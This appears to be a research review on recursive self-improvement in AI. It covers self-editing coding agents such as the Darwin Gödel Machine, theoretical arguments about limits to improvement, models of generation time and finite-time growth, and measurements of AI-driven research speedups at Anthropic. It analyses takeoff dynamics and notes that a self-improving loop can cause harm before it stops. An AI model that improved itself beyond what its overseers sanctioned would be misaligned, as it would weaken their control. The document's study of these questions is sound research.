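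The Darwin Gödel Machine found its best SWE-bench agent late in its run. One of that agent's ancestors, which scored lower than its own parent, appeared at iteration 56, so the best agent came after that. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have produced a better one. Finding the best agent late is weak evidence that it would have, because even if all 80 versions were independent random draws, the best would have a 30% chance of being among the last 24.

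Versions of the system with parts removed did level off. When the starting agent made all the edits, the gains soon tapered off and the best score was 39%. Without the archive, each new version built on the latest working one, and 80 iterations raised the score only to 23%.

Choosing the best of many versions also exaggerates the gain, because a version can come out on top partly by luck. On the Polyglot tasks used during the search, the Darwin Gödel Machine's initial agent scored 14.0% and its best agent scored 38.0%. On the full benchmark, the same two agents scored 14.2% and 30.7%, so the gain was 16.5 points rather than 24.

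The Mendel Gödel Machine scores 93.2% on Polyglot, which leaves fewer than 7 points to gain. Its gains on that benchmark would soon have to slow, even if the agent kept getting better at programming.

### Better edits or better selection?

These systems show the editor a failed task so that the failure will guide the edit. Rong He's *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (October 2026) checks whether it does, using the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs. The system usually picks the task at random from the parent agent's failures, so if the edits address what went wrong, they should repair that task more often than the parent's other failures.

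Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the task that had prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The analysis would probably have detected an advantage over chance of 8 percentage points or more. An edit could still be useful if it removed a weakness behind many failures, because it would then repair other failed tasks as often as the one that prompted it. However, a typical edit repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six others, so the average net effect was small.

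The loop can still improve, because it favors the edits that happen to work. Rong He simulated the SWE-bench runs with edits whose true effects averaged zero but varied as much as those of the real edits. The median best score was 51%, compared with the actual 50%. For the run without an archive, which does not select by score, the simulation gave 24%, compared with the actual 23%. Selection alone would have been enough to produce the gains, though the simulation does not prove that it did.

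Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is also better at improving itself. In the logs, though, higher-scoring agents did not make better edits, and the average effect of an edit fell by 2.1 points every ten generations. Self-editing did increase the share of attempts that produced a working agent. On SWE-bench, that share rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second when agents edited themselves, but fell from 42% to 23% when the starting agent edited all its descendants.

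This is evidence of recursion, since a modified agent could still produce working successors. But the share cannot exceed 100%, so a rise from 43% can multiply the number of working candidates per attempt by at most 2.3.

Rong He also ran controlled experiments in which a small Qwen model revised its own written instructions after seeing a failed question and the correct answer. The edits fixed the question shown 52% of the time and other failed questions 27% of the time, but the overall score fell by an average of 19 points. They fixed 28% of the wrong answers and broke 31% of the right ones. If those rates stayed the same, repeatedly editing without selecting among the edits would move the score towards 28/(28 + 31), or 47%, from a starting score of 79.4%.

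When the instructions contained planted errors, the starting score was only 53.3%, and the edits raised it by 5.4 points. They fixed 25% of the wrong answers and broke 11% of the right ones, which implies a ceiling of about 69%. The same editor did harm when there were no such obvious mistakes to correct.

Most of the broken answers produced under revisions of the original instructions had problems of form, such as running out of space before giving an answer. In a second study, Rong He prevented the editor from changing the instructions about length and format. Edits to the error-free instructions then lowered the score on new questions by only 0.2 to 1.0 points. Protecting this part of the program prevented most of the damage but did not produce new gains.

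### Predicting which edits will work

If most edits are neutral or harmful, a loop could save time by predicting which ones are worth testing. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, another study from October 2026, tries this with a simple formula that predicts a new version's score from its parent's score and eight numbers summarizing the text of the edit. The system first tests 96 edits to fit the formula. It then runs for 24 steps, proposing eight edits at each step and testing only the one with the highest predicted score.

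The comparison method chooses parents the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine and gets the same total number of test evaluations. It doesn't need to fit a formula, so it can test 144 new versions on Polyglot and 176 on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems. Both methods use frozen models. The scores below are averages over twelve runs, on tasks not used in the search.

| Model and benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel selection | Predicting scores |
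|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |

The predictions correlated only weakly with the real results (rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.34). On HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, the 95% interval for the advantage over Huxley-Gödel selection runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points, so the two methods may be equally good. Even so, the predicting method got at least similar results from 24 steps instead of 144 or 176. It used about two-thirds or more of its budget to fit the formula, so counting only its steps would greatly understate the resources it used.

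Much of the improvement came early. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval+, the best of the 96 edits used to fit the formula scored 85.1%, and all 96 were within two edits of the starting agent. The next 24 steps added about 1.5 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero. All the runs had fixed budgets, so they do not show whether the remaining gains would have run out or only required larger budgets.

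### Changing the model

Replacing the frozen model after the search shows how much the final score depends on that model. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into their SWE-bench agents, the starting agent scored 19.0%, about the same as with the older model, while the best evolved agent rose from 50.0% to 59.5%. The newer model therefore helped only once the scaffold could use it. The evolved agent scored 33.0% with o3-mini. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred poorly, scoring only about one point higher than the starting agent with two other models.

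Liu and colleagues found larger benefits from changing models. A scaffold evolved with Qwen on SWE-bench raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 45.0% to 75.0%. Their Polyglot scaffold scored 96.9% on the full benchmark with the same DeepSeek model. If V*(W) exists, it must depend on the model. The true ceilings could be higher than these scores, since each score measures only what one scaffold achieved with one model.

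A system that also retrains its model can raise V*(W) itself. Zhang and colleagues left retraining for later work because of the computation it would take. *HELIX* (2026) proposes a cycle that changes the model and the scaffold together, and companies that use AI to help develop new models also change the weights.

Gains from retraining may not last. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) compares methods that train coding agents on tasks they generate themselves. R-Zero, which rewards answers that agree with a majority vote, gained 0.6 points on SWE-bench in its first iteration but later fell to 0.8 points below the original agent. Two others, SPIRAL and Absolute-Zero, peaked at the second iteration and declined at the third. This fits a survey by Chen and colleagues, which found that self-improvement was strongest with reliable checks such as formal verification and weakest when models judged themselves.

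The Socratic-SWE method, which draws on records of the agent's earlier work, was still improving in its third iteration. The three iterations added 3.6, 2.2 and 2.0 points, for a total gain of 7.8 points and a final score of 50.4%. Three values are too few to tell whether the gains were shrinking towards zero or settling at about two points per iteration.

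## Whether theoretical limits rule out rapid self-improvement

The runs in the previous section all ended when their budgets ran out, so they cannot show how far self-improvement could go. Some researchers have argued from theory that hard problems, a lack of new information or the laws of physics must hold a self-improving system back. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued instead that each gain in ability should make another one possible.

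### Hard problems

The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. It is NP-hard, which means a polynomial-time method for solving it exactly would also provide one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy infers that some problems will always have only approximate solutions, and that better approximations will come from more hardware rather than more intelligence. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* adds that self-improvement is probably one of these problems. It cites a proof by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm that it is NP-hard to find the best way to divide a system's time among several tasks, when each task has an algorithm whose answer improves the longer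 it runs.

According to the argument described in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, if most important tasks are this hard, even the best system can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. This brings only slightly larger rewards, which have small consequences in the long run. The essay accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but disputes the premises.

NP-hardness concerns solving every case of a problem exactly, including the hardest. The number of possible round trips through 85,900 cities has about 386,500 digits, yet researchers have found the shortest route for a problem of that size. For another problem with 1,904,711 cities, they had found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length by 2007. The simplex method is fast in practice, although its worst case takes exponential time. A self-improving system only needs a better way to divide its time than its current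 version uses, even if it isn't the best possible.

The essay also argues that better code and hardware can make one system many times faster than another, letting it handle problems twice or ten times as large. Whether the speedup is enough for that depends on how quickly the required computation grows with input size n. With a million times as much computation, a system can handle inputs 1,000 times as large if the requirement grows as n², but only about 20 more items if it doubles with each additional item. For problems of the second kind, approximation is a much better reply to the argument from theoretical limits than speed is.

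Small advantages can also have large consequences. A system that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%.

The writer Ramez Naam, whom the essay quotes, applies the argument to designing AI. He calculates that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. But this assumes that the team could design a mind no more intelligent than itself, which contradicts the premise that it built an AI twice as intelligent.

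In a follow-up, Naam assumes instead that a mind of intelligence 1 can build one of intelligence 2. With the same time and hardware for each design, a mind of intelligence 2 can build one of 2.83, which can build one of 3.36, and the series levels off at 4. Naam is right that progress runs out under these conditions, but the level at which it stops depends on the resources for each design. With a hundred times as much computation per design, the limit would be 400.

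### Limits on what is computable

A related argument is about what a system could compute given unlimited time. Yampolskiy cites Jiří Wiedermann, who places the upper limit of human-level intelligence at a level called Σ₂, which contains questions of the form "is there some x that passes a mechanical test with every y?" Wiedermann expects future machines to remain within such limits but to be much faster and more reliable than people at solving the problems people can solve.

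The logician Selmer Bringsjord argues that a machine limited to what Turing machines can compute could never create one that exceeds this limit, so AI could never become far more intelligent than people. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, replies that a difference in intelligence does not require a difference in what can be computed. If people are within the limit, so are mice, apes and Einstein, yet they differ greatly in intelligence, and nothing suggests that people are near the top of the range. Lu's theorem on self-revision leaves the same room for improvement.

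Yampolskiy also offers a short proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, but can after rewriting itself. The rewriting was part of what the original program did, so the original program could solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof shows only that the original program could solve the problem by rewriting itself first. By the same reasoning, a student who will later learn algebra can already solve equations before the first lesson. The proof does not account for how long the solution takes, and the improved program might solve in a second a problem that would take the original years.

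### The information argument

Another argument relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits.

Suppose a deterministic program outputs an improved version of itself, that version outputs the next, and so on, with no outside information. You can reconstruct the nth version from just the first version and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. Matt Mahoney used this reasoning to prove that the complexity of the nth version grows no faster than a constant times log n.

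The same reasoning applies to computing steps. At a billion steps a second, a program takes about 37 years to run 2⁶⁰ steps, and those steps can add only about 60 bits to its complexity, apart from a small overhead. Two unknown ten-digit phone numbers contain more information than that, at about 33 bits each. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, had earlier listed a stronger claim among the arguments against recursive self-improvement, that no Turing machine can output a machine more complex than itself. Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample in which each machine outputs a copy of itself with its model number increased by 1. This produces infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many can be as simple as the first, so some machine must output one more complex than itself.

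The machines in de Blanc's example become more complex without getting any better. McCabe (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, accepts the counterexample but argues that complexity is the wrong thing to measure. A billion identical computers can do far more work than one, but they are only slightly more complex, because "make a billion of these" is a short instruction.

### Ability from computation alone

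DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. The rules of both games and its learning method are simple to describe, so by Kolmogorov's measure the final version contains little more information than the starting code and the length of training. Yet the final version plays far better than the untrained one, and better than any person.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computation. Such an observer could work out the consequences of the rules whenever it needed them, but a real player has only minutes to choose a move and benefits greatly from having worked them out beforehand.

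Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules determine how a grid of cells changes. An observer with unlimited computing power can simulate every cell, but a limited observer does better by learning which patterns move across the grid as stable objects and what happens when they collide. These objects are not part of the rules, so the observer has learned structure that is not written in the program that produced the data.

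Researchers can roughly estimate epiplexity from how a neural network's prediction error falls during training. The more the network has to learn before the error levels off, the higher the estimate. Finzi and colleagues emphasize that a high estimate does not guarantee that what the network has learned will help with any particular task. Their work explains how computation can produce useful structure, but not how much a self-improving system would gain from it.

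*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* similarly argues that a machine that can build a successor could in principle simulate it instead, but that the successor may run much faster than the simulation. Hutter's algorithm, which looks for provably faster programs, would produce this kind of speedup if its search were computationally feasible.

### Systems that take in data

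Mahoney's bound also requires that nothing enter the system from outside. His concept of recursive self-improvement includes this condition, and in a message quoted in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), he excludes machine learning, human education and evolution from it. He acknowledges in the same message that his formal definition does not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from one that produces better output when given more time.

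The coding agents in the previous section would not meet Mahoney's condition, because they receive test results on tasks that people have collected. Each bit of data can add at most one bit of complexity, so a gigabyte can add up to eight billion bits, compared with 60 bits from 2⁶⁰ steps of computation. Random choices can also add complexity, though random bits are not useful in themselves.

The information argument does apply to a sealed system. It could prove new theorems or get better at chess, but it could not discover which of two new drugs is safer unless its starting information already implied the answer. Without that information, it would have to run an experiment or learn from someone who had, and the pace of experiments could then limit how fast it improves.

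### Physical limits

Every computer needs matter and energy, and signals within it cannot travel faster than light. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy therefore argues that achievable intelligence has a definite upper limit, though he concedes that current systems are probably very far from it. A process that eventually reached the limit would still seem to produce superintelligence.

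*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a rough research note, estimates how far away the limits are. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were more hardware. For example, software that halves the computation needed for a result doubles effective compute.

| Source of progress | Possible increase in effective compute | Equivalent doublings |
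|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 10¹³ times | 43 |
| More efficient chips | about 10⁶ times | 20 |
| More chips, using energy available on Earth | about 10⁵ times | 17 |
| More chips, using all the sun's energy | a further 10⁹ times | 30 |
| All of these together | about 10³³ times | 110 |

Davidson and colleagues base their software estimate on the brain. They put lifetime human learning at 10²⁴ operations and assume that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If an operation in GPT-6 is as useful as one in the brain, matching the brain's efficiency would bring a 10⁵-fold improvement. They multiply this by a further 10⁴ to 10¹² because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution is unlikely to have found the best learning method. The total improvement ranges from 10⁹-fold to 10¹⁷-fold, with a midpoint of 10¹³ on a log scale.

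The chip estimate is on firmer ground because it uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. Davidson and colleagues calculate that chips near this limit could perform about 3×10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might be more efficient still. To estimate the number of chips, they assume that AI's share of the world's electricity could grow 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses.

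The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that hardware is already approaching its limits and that algorithms will follow. Davidson and colleagues partly agree about hardware, expecting only about a 200-fold improvement from current kinds of chips. But even if their estimate of possible software gains were a billion times too high, software alone could still increase effective compute 10,000-fold.

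The 110 doublings are an upper bound of the M/d kind, small compared with most of the bounds in earlier sections. It gives little information about what would happen before the last doubling. Davidson and colleagues note that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches any physical limit. Doubling effective compute also doesn't necessarily double a system's ability.

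### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's argument has three steps. People will build human-level AI, which will lead to AI more intelligent than people, and that in turn to AI as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond mice. He expects the first step within centuries and each later step within decades of the one before. He also allows for exceptions, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build successors.

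The last step relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the thesis needs to hold for only 49 generations to produce a system more than 100 times as intelligent as the original.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each generation as better than the last by at least some fixed amount. This definition rules out such a series, but it leaves open whether every generation could produce a successor that much better. Chalmers acknowledged that the prospects for an intelligence explosion may depend largely on this question.

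The outcome depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If the first generation gains 1 point and each later one gains half as much as the last, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never reaches 2. If the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the total has no limit, but it takes 12,367 generations to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. The total can therefore grow without limit even if progress would seem negligible for almost the entire run.

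Early gains may not reveal whether total improvement has a limit, as with the coding agents approaching different ceilings. If each gain is half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the system never becomes more than about 21% better than it was at the start. If the gain is instead 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on), the system eventually exceeds any level, but takes about 620 generations to double.

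Whether gains shrink can also depend on the scale used to measure them. Suppose a system fails half its tasks and each generation halves the failure rate. Its success rate goes from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, so each gain is half the last. But the average number of tasks it attempts up to and including its first failure doubles each generation, from 2 to 4 to 8. The proportionality thesis could be false on the first scale and true on the second, so it means little without a measure of intelligence that tracks something people care about.

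### Evidence on the thesis

Chalmers supports the thesis by observing that small differences in design ability often lead to large differences in what people design. He also considers a parallel argument about teaching, in which a teacher better than any other could train still better teachers, who could train better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Few people would expect this, because a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The limits of the human brain might explain why teaching differs from AI design, but the example shows that the argument depends on the facts about each activity.

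The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the thesis has too little support. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his critique, the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. He argues that computers have not become 33 million times as intelligent, so intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. This is evidence of diminishing returns to one input, but it does not directly measure how much a better designer improves the next design.

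Rong He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs comes closer to measuring this. Agents that scored higher did not make better edits, which counts against the thesis for one kind of system, in which the language model never changed. The result does not settle what would happen if each generation could also train a better model.

### Two invalid inferences

A very large upper bound does not imply that a process is slow. Policy iteration, for example, usually finishes within a few rounds despite its enormous worst-case bound. Showing that self-improvement must be slow would require a lower bound that applies to the tasks and proposals the system actually encounters. Researchers designed the known exponential examples to be slow for particular methods. Hutter's algorithm is impractical because of its enormous constants, but other ways of searching for better programs may be much faster.

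A process that provably terminates can still run for many steps and do harm. If a loop can accept at most 40 steps and each step doubles the system's speed, the final version is about a trillion times as fast as the first. Harm could occur before the last step, and a system that stops improving keeps the abilities it has gained. For example, computers have solved checkers, so a program that uses the solution cannot improve, but it still plays perfectly.

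## From number of steps to calendar time

A self-improvement loop's running time is the sum of the times its steps take, so a limit on the number of steps gives a date only if we also know how long each step takes. A loop that stops after 40 steps runs for 40 years if each step takes a year, but only 40 days if each takes a day. If the steps get shorter fast enough, infinitely many can fit into a few years.

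### Adding up generation times

Suppose an AI system takes 12 months to produce its first successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The first n generations take 24 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) months in total. This is always less than 24, so infinitely many generations would fit into 24 months.

If no generation can take less than one month, the first four take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 22.5 months and every later one takes a month, so the loop completes 101 generations in ten years. With a minimum of one day, it would complete about 2,900 in the same period.

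Generation times can also approach zero too slowly for infinitely many generations to fit in a finite time. If the nth generation takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total time grows without limit, as does the sum of the gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in the previous section. With 12/n² months instead, infinitely many generations take only about 19.7 months.

These examples assume that every pass through the loop produces an accepted step. If the gate rejects nine out of ten proposals and every proposal needs a full pass, the average wait for an accepted step is ten times as long.

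### Growth that reaches infinity

Most mathematical models of recursive self-improvement treat progress as continuous. A standard equation is

dA/dt = c × A^(1+k)

where A is the system's ability, c sets the overall speed and k measures the feedback. If k is 0, A grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. If k is above 0, the percentage rises as A rises. Starting from A₀ and integrating gives

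1/(k × A₀ᵏ) − 1/(k × Aᵏ) = c × t

As A grows without limit, the second term approaches zero, so A reaches infinity at time 1/(k × c × A₀ᵏ). With A₀ = 1, k = 1 and c = 1/2 per year, A reaches infinity in two years. It first doubles after 12 months, then after another 6, then another 3, as in the example with halving generation times. With k = 0.1 instead, it takes 20 years to reach infinity.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an early model of this kind in 1985, which the philosopher Toby Ord summarizes in an analysis of how explosive self-improvement could be. Suppose AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed still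 becomes infinite in a finite time if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. People who use these equations usually think something will stop the growth first, but the equations might still describe a large part of it. Exponential growth is similarly useful for describing a population that will eventually run out of food.

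### Why generation time has to approach zero

In a continuous equation, every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next one. Actual AI development moves in steps, because a new model cannot help with research until somebody has trained it. Ord shows that developing in steps changes the conditions under which infinite growth is possible.

Suppose each generation adds A² to the system's ability A. From a starting level of 1, the first five generations reach 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each generation takes a year, the system is at 2 after one year, when the solution to the corresponding continuous equation reaches infinity. The stepwise version always stays finite because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount.

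Ord proves that ability becomes infinite in finite time exactly when two conditions both hold. The times taken by successive generations must have a finite sum, which he calls the Zeno condition, and ability must grow without bound over infinitely many generations.

For example, suppose loop A multiplies its ability by a trillion in each generation, and its nth generation takes 12/n months. Loop B adds only 1/n points in its nth generation, which takes 12/n² months. Loop B's ability becomes infinite after 19.7 months, and loop A's never does. But loop A has multiplied its ability by 10²⁴ by month 18, while loop B has gained only 3.3 points by month 19. Loop B needs about 1.5×10⁴³ generations to gain 100 points, and it completes nearly all of them in an immeasurably short time just before its ability becomes infinite. Knowing whether growth becomes infinite therefore does little to help us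 predict how dangerous a system might be after a year and a half.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Ord thinks other researchers have neglected growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time. This class is narrow in continuous models. If dA/dt = A × ln A, A grows as an exponential of an exponential, which stays finite at every time, but if dA/dt = A × (ln A)², A reaches infinity in finite time. Models that use only powers of A miss this class, because any power above 1 leads to infinity.

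If generation time has a minimum, the class widens to include every loop whose percentage gain per generation keeps rising without limit. Suppose a system improves by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. It is about 310 times better after a year and about 81 million times better after two. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, but its ability is finite in every month. A shrinking doubling time does not show that generation time is shrinking, because the gain per generation may be rising instead.

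Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out infinite growth without strong assumptions about what happens later. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In the second, it learns by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers.

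Whether a value becomes infinite can depend on the choice of measure. Taking the logarithm of a score can turn exponential growth into linear growth but can't make an infinite value finite, while some other changes of scale can. For example, if a system's success rate reaches 100%, the average number of tasks it completes between failures becomes infinite, though nothing extraordinary has happened. Ord applies this point to the time horizon, a widely used measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of that type, but the system could still be slow to learn or lack creativity.

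Ord does not find the obstacles to infinite growth reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

### What sets the minimum

Faster research shortens only part of a generation. Suppose a 12-month generation consists of nine months of research and three months of training and testing. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the generation takes 3.9 months. If AI makes it a hundred times as fast, the generation takes 3.09 months. Speeding up the research alone cannot bring the total below three months.

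Feedback loops in AI development vary widely in length. Ord estimates that designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades, while improving pretraining would take months. Redesigning the scaffold around a model can take seconds. But a fast loop usually improves only a small part of the system, so its gains are likely to run out soon if the other parts stay the same.

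Experiments add to the delay because researchers have to see the results before choosing what to try next. Experiments also used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs used 10%, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

The supply of chips can also delay a generation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total number of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, if each generation needed ten times as many chips as the last, the wait between generations would be about 23 months. A company could shorten the wait by using more efficient algorithms or buying a larger share of the chips.

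The new model then needs testing. For its preliminary evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. More machines can run more tests at once, but they cannot shorten a single test in which each action depends on the result of the last. If a task takes the model a week, the test takes at least a week. The same problem affects research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, a research institute, on how limits to parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI does all the research.

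If generation time reaches a minimum and each generation still improves the system by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again. With a 10% gain per generation, a loop that takes a year per generation improves the system by 10% a year, while one that takes a month improves it by a factor of 3.1 a year. Ord therefore expects that an intelligence explosion could have several phases. Ability would first grow exponentially at the pace of human research, then faster than exponentially as generations got shorter, then exponentially again at the pace of machines, before leveling off at some maximum.

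Public information on current generation times is limited. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026. These dates are a month or two apart. But a company can work on several models at once, so the gap between two finished models may be much shorter than the time one model takes to help create the next.

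### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could be self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. This can happen well before AI does all the research. Even full automation does not guarantee it, because new ideas may become harder to find.

The basic model measures ability by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of performance needs half as much computation to train. More efficient algorithms affect research directly by making further improvements easier or harder to find. They also make AI systems more capable, and those systems then help with the research, which forms a feedback loop. The model measures these effects with elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the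 product of the elasticities along it. Progress accelerates by itself if the direct effect and the strength of the loop add up to more than 1, which is equivalent to k > 0 in the growth equation.

Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.3% and raises AI capabilities by 0.5%. If each 1% gain in capabilities raises the rate of discovery by 0.8%, the 1% gain in efficiency raises the rate of discovery by 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7% in total. Efficiency then keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. If each 1% gain in capabilities instead raised the rate of discovery by 1.5%, the total would be 1.05%, and progress would speed up by itself.

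To compare the model with real data, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional point to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9% per point and fourfold at 15%.

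They call this a rough calculation, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and say the figure has been rising recently. Two of the paper's nine contributors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, wrote in a July note (METR 2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even if the total passes 1, it may later fall below 1 again. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also consider that AI might get much better at improving algorithms but not much better at most other work.

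Economic growth could strengthen the feedback, since a more capable AI system earns more money, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower, so their main calculation omits them.

Naam estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger, going from 9% to 15%.

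Naam emphasizes that AI still often needs help with real research. On OpenAI's internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. Naam estimates that the models could complete tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% reliability, with no clear improvement in the first seven months of 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's own coding tasks was three hours, though Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable. The 15-minute figure is evidence against fully autonomous research in the near future, but AI can still speed up research by helping people.

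### Measurements at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models lead. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. People still supervised this work. Naam points out that AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's chart but completed none of them autonomously.

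Such an index measures who does the work, not how fast the company progresses. If the 26% that Claude led had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have been only about 1.35 times as fast. A larger speedup requires AI to also help with the work that people lead.

Other figures describe the output of individual employees. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled the average researcher's output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old and notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

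METR's most detailed evidence comes from its investigation at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, when it examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR published its results on 5 November. Its main conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

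A narrower estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

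Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models, give lower figures, which Zvi Mowshowitz compares with METR's in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The September card for Opus 5.5 gives a speedup of at least 1.5, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gives about 1.7. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes newer, unreleased models. The three estimates do not conflict, because the Opus figure is a minimum and both Anthropic figures lie within METR's confidence interval.

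| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | Share of AI research and development that Claude led in August 2026 | 26% |
| Anthropic's code counts | Code merged per contributor per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times |
| Kwa | A researcher's total output, inferred from the code counts | more than 2 times |
| Informal polls of Anthropic employees | Their own productivity with the newest internal model | about 12 times |
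| Opus 5.5 system card | Speed of AI progress | at least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Speed of AI progress | about 1.7 times |
| METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) | Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025, including unreleased models | 1.9 times |

The polls give by far the highest speedup, but METR treats them as very weak evidence. Employees gave quick answers on Slack, and a company does not progress 12 times as fast just because its employees feel 12 times as productive. They may still have to wait for experiments, or spend the time they save on less important work.

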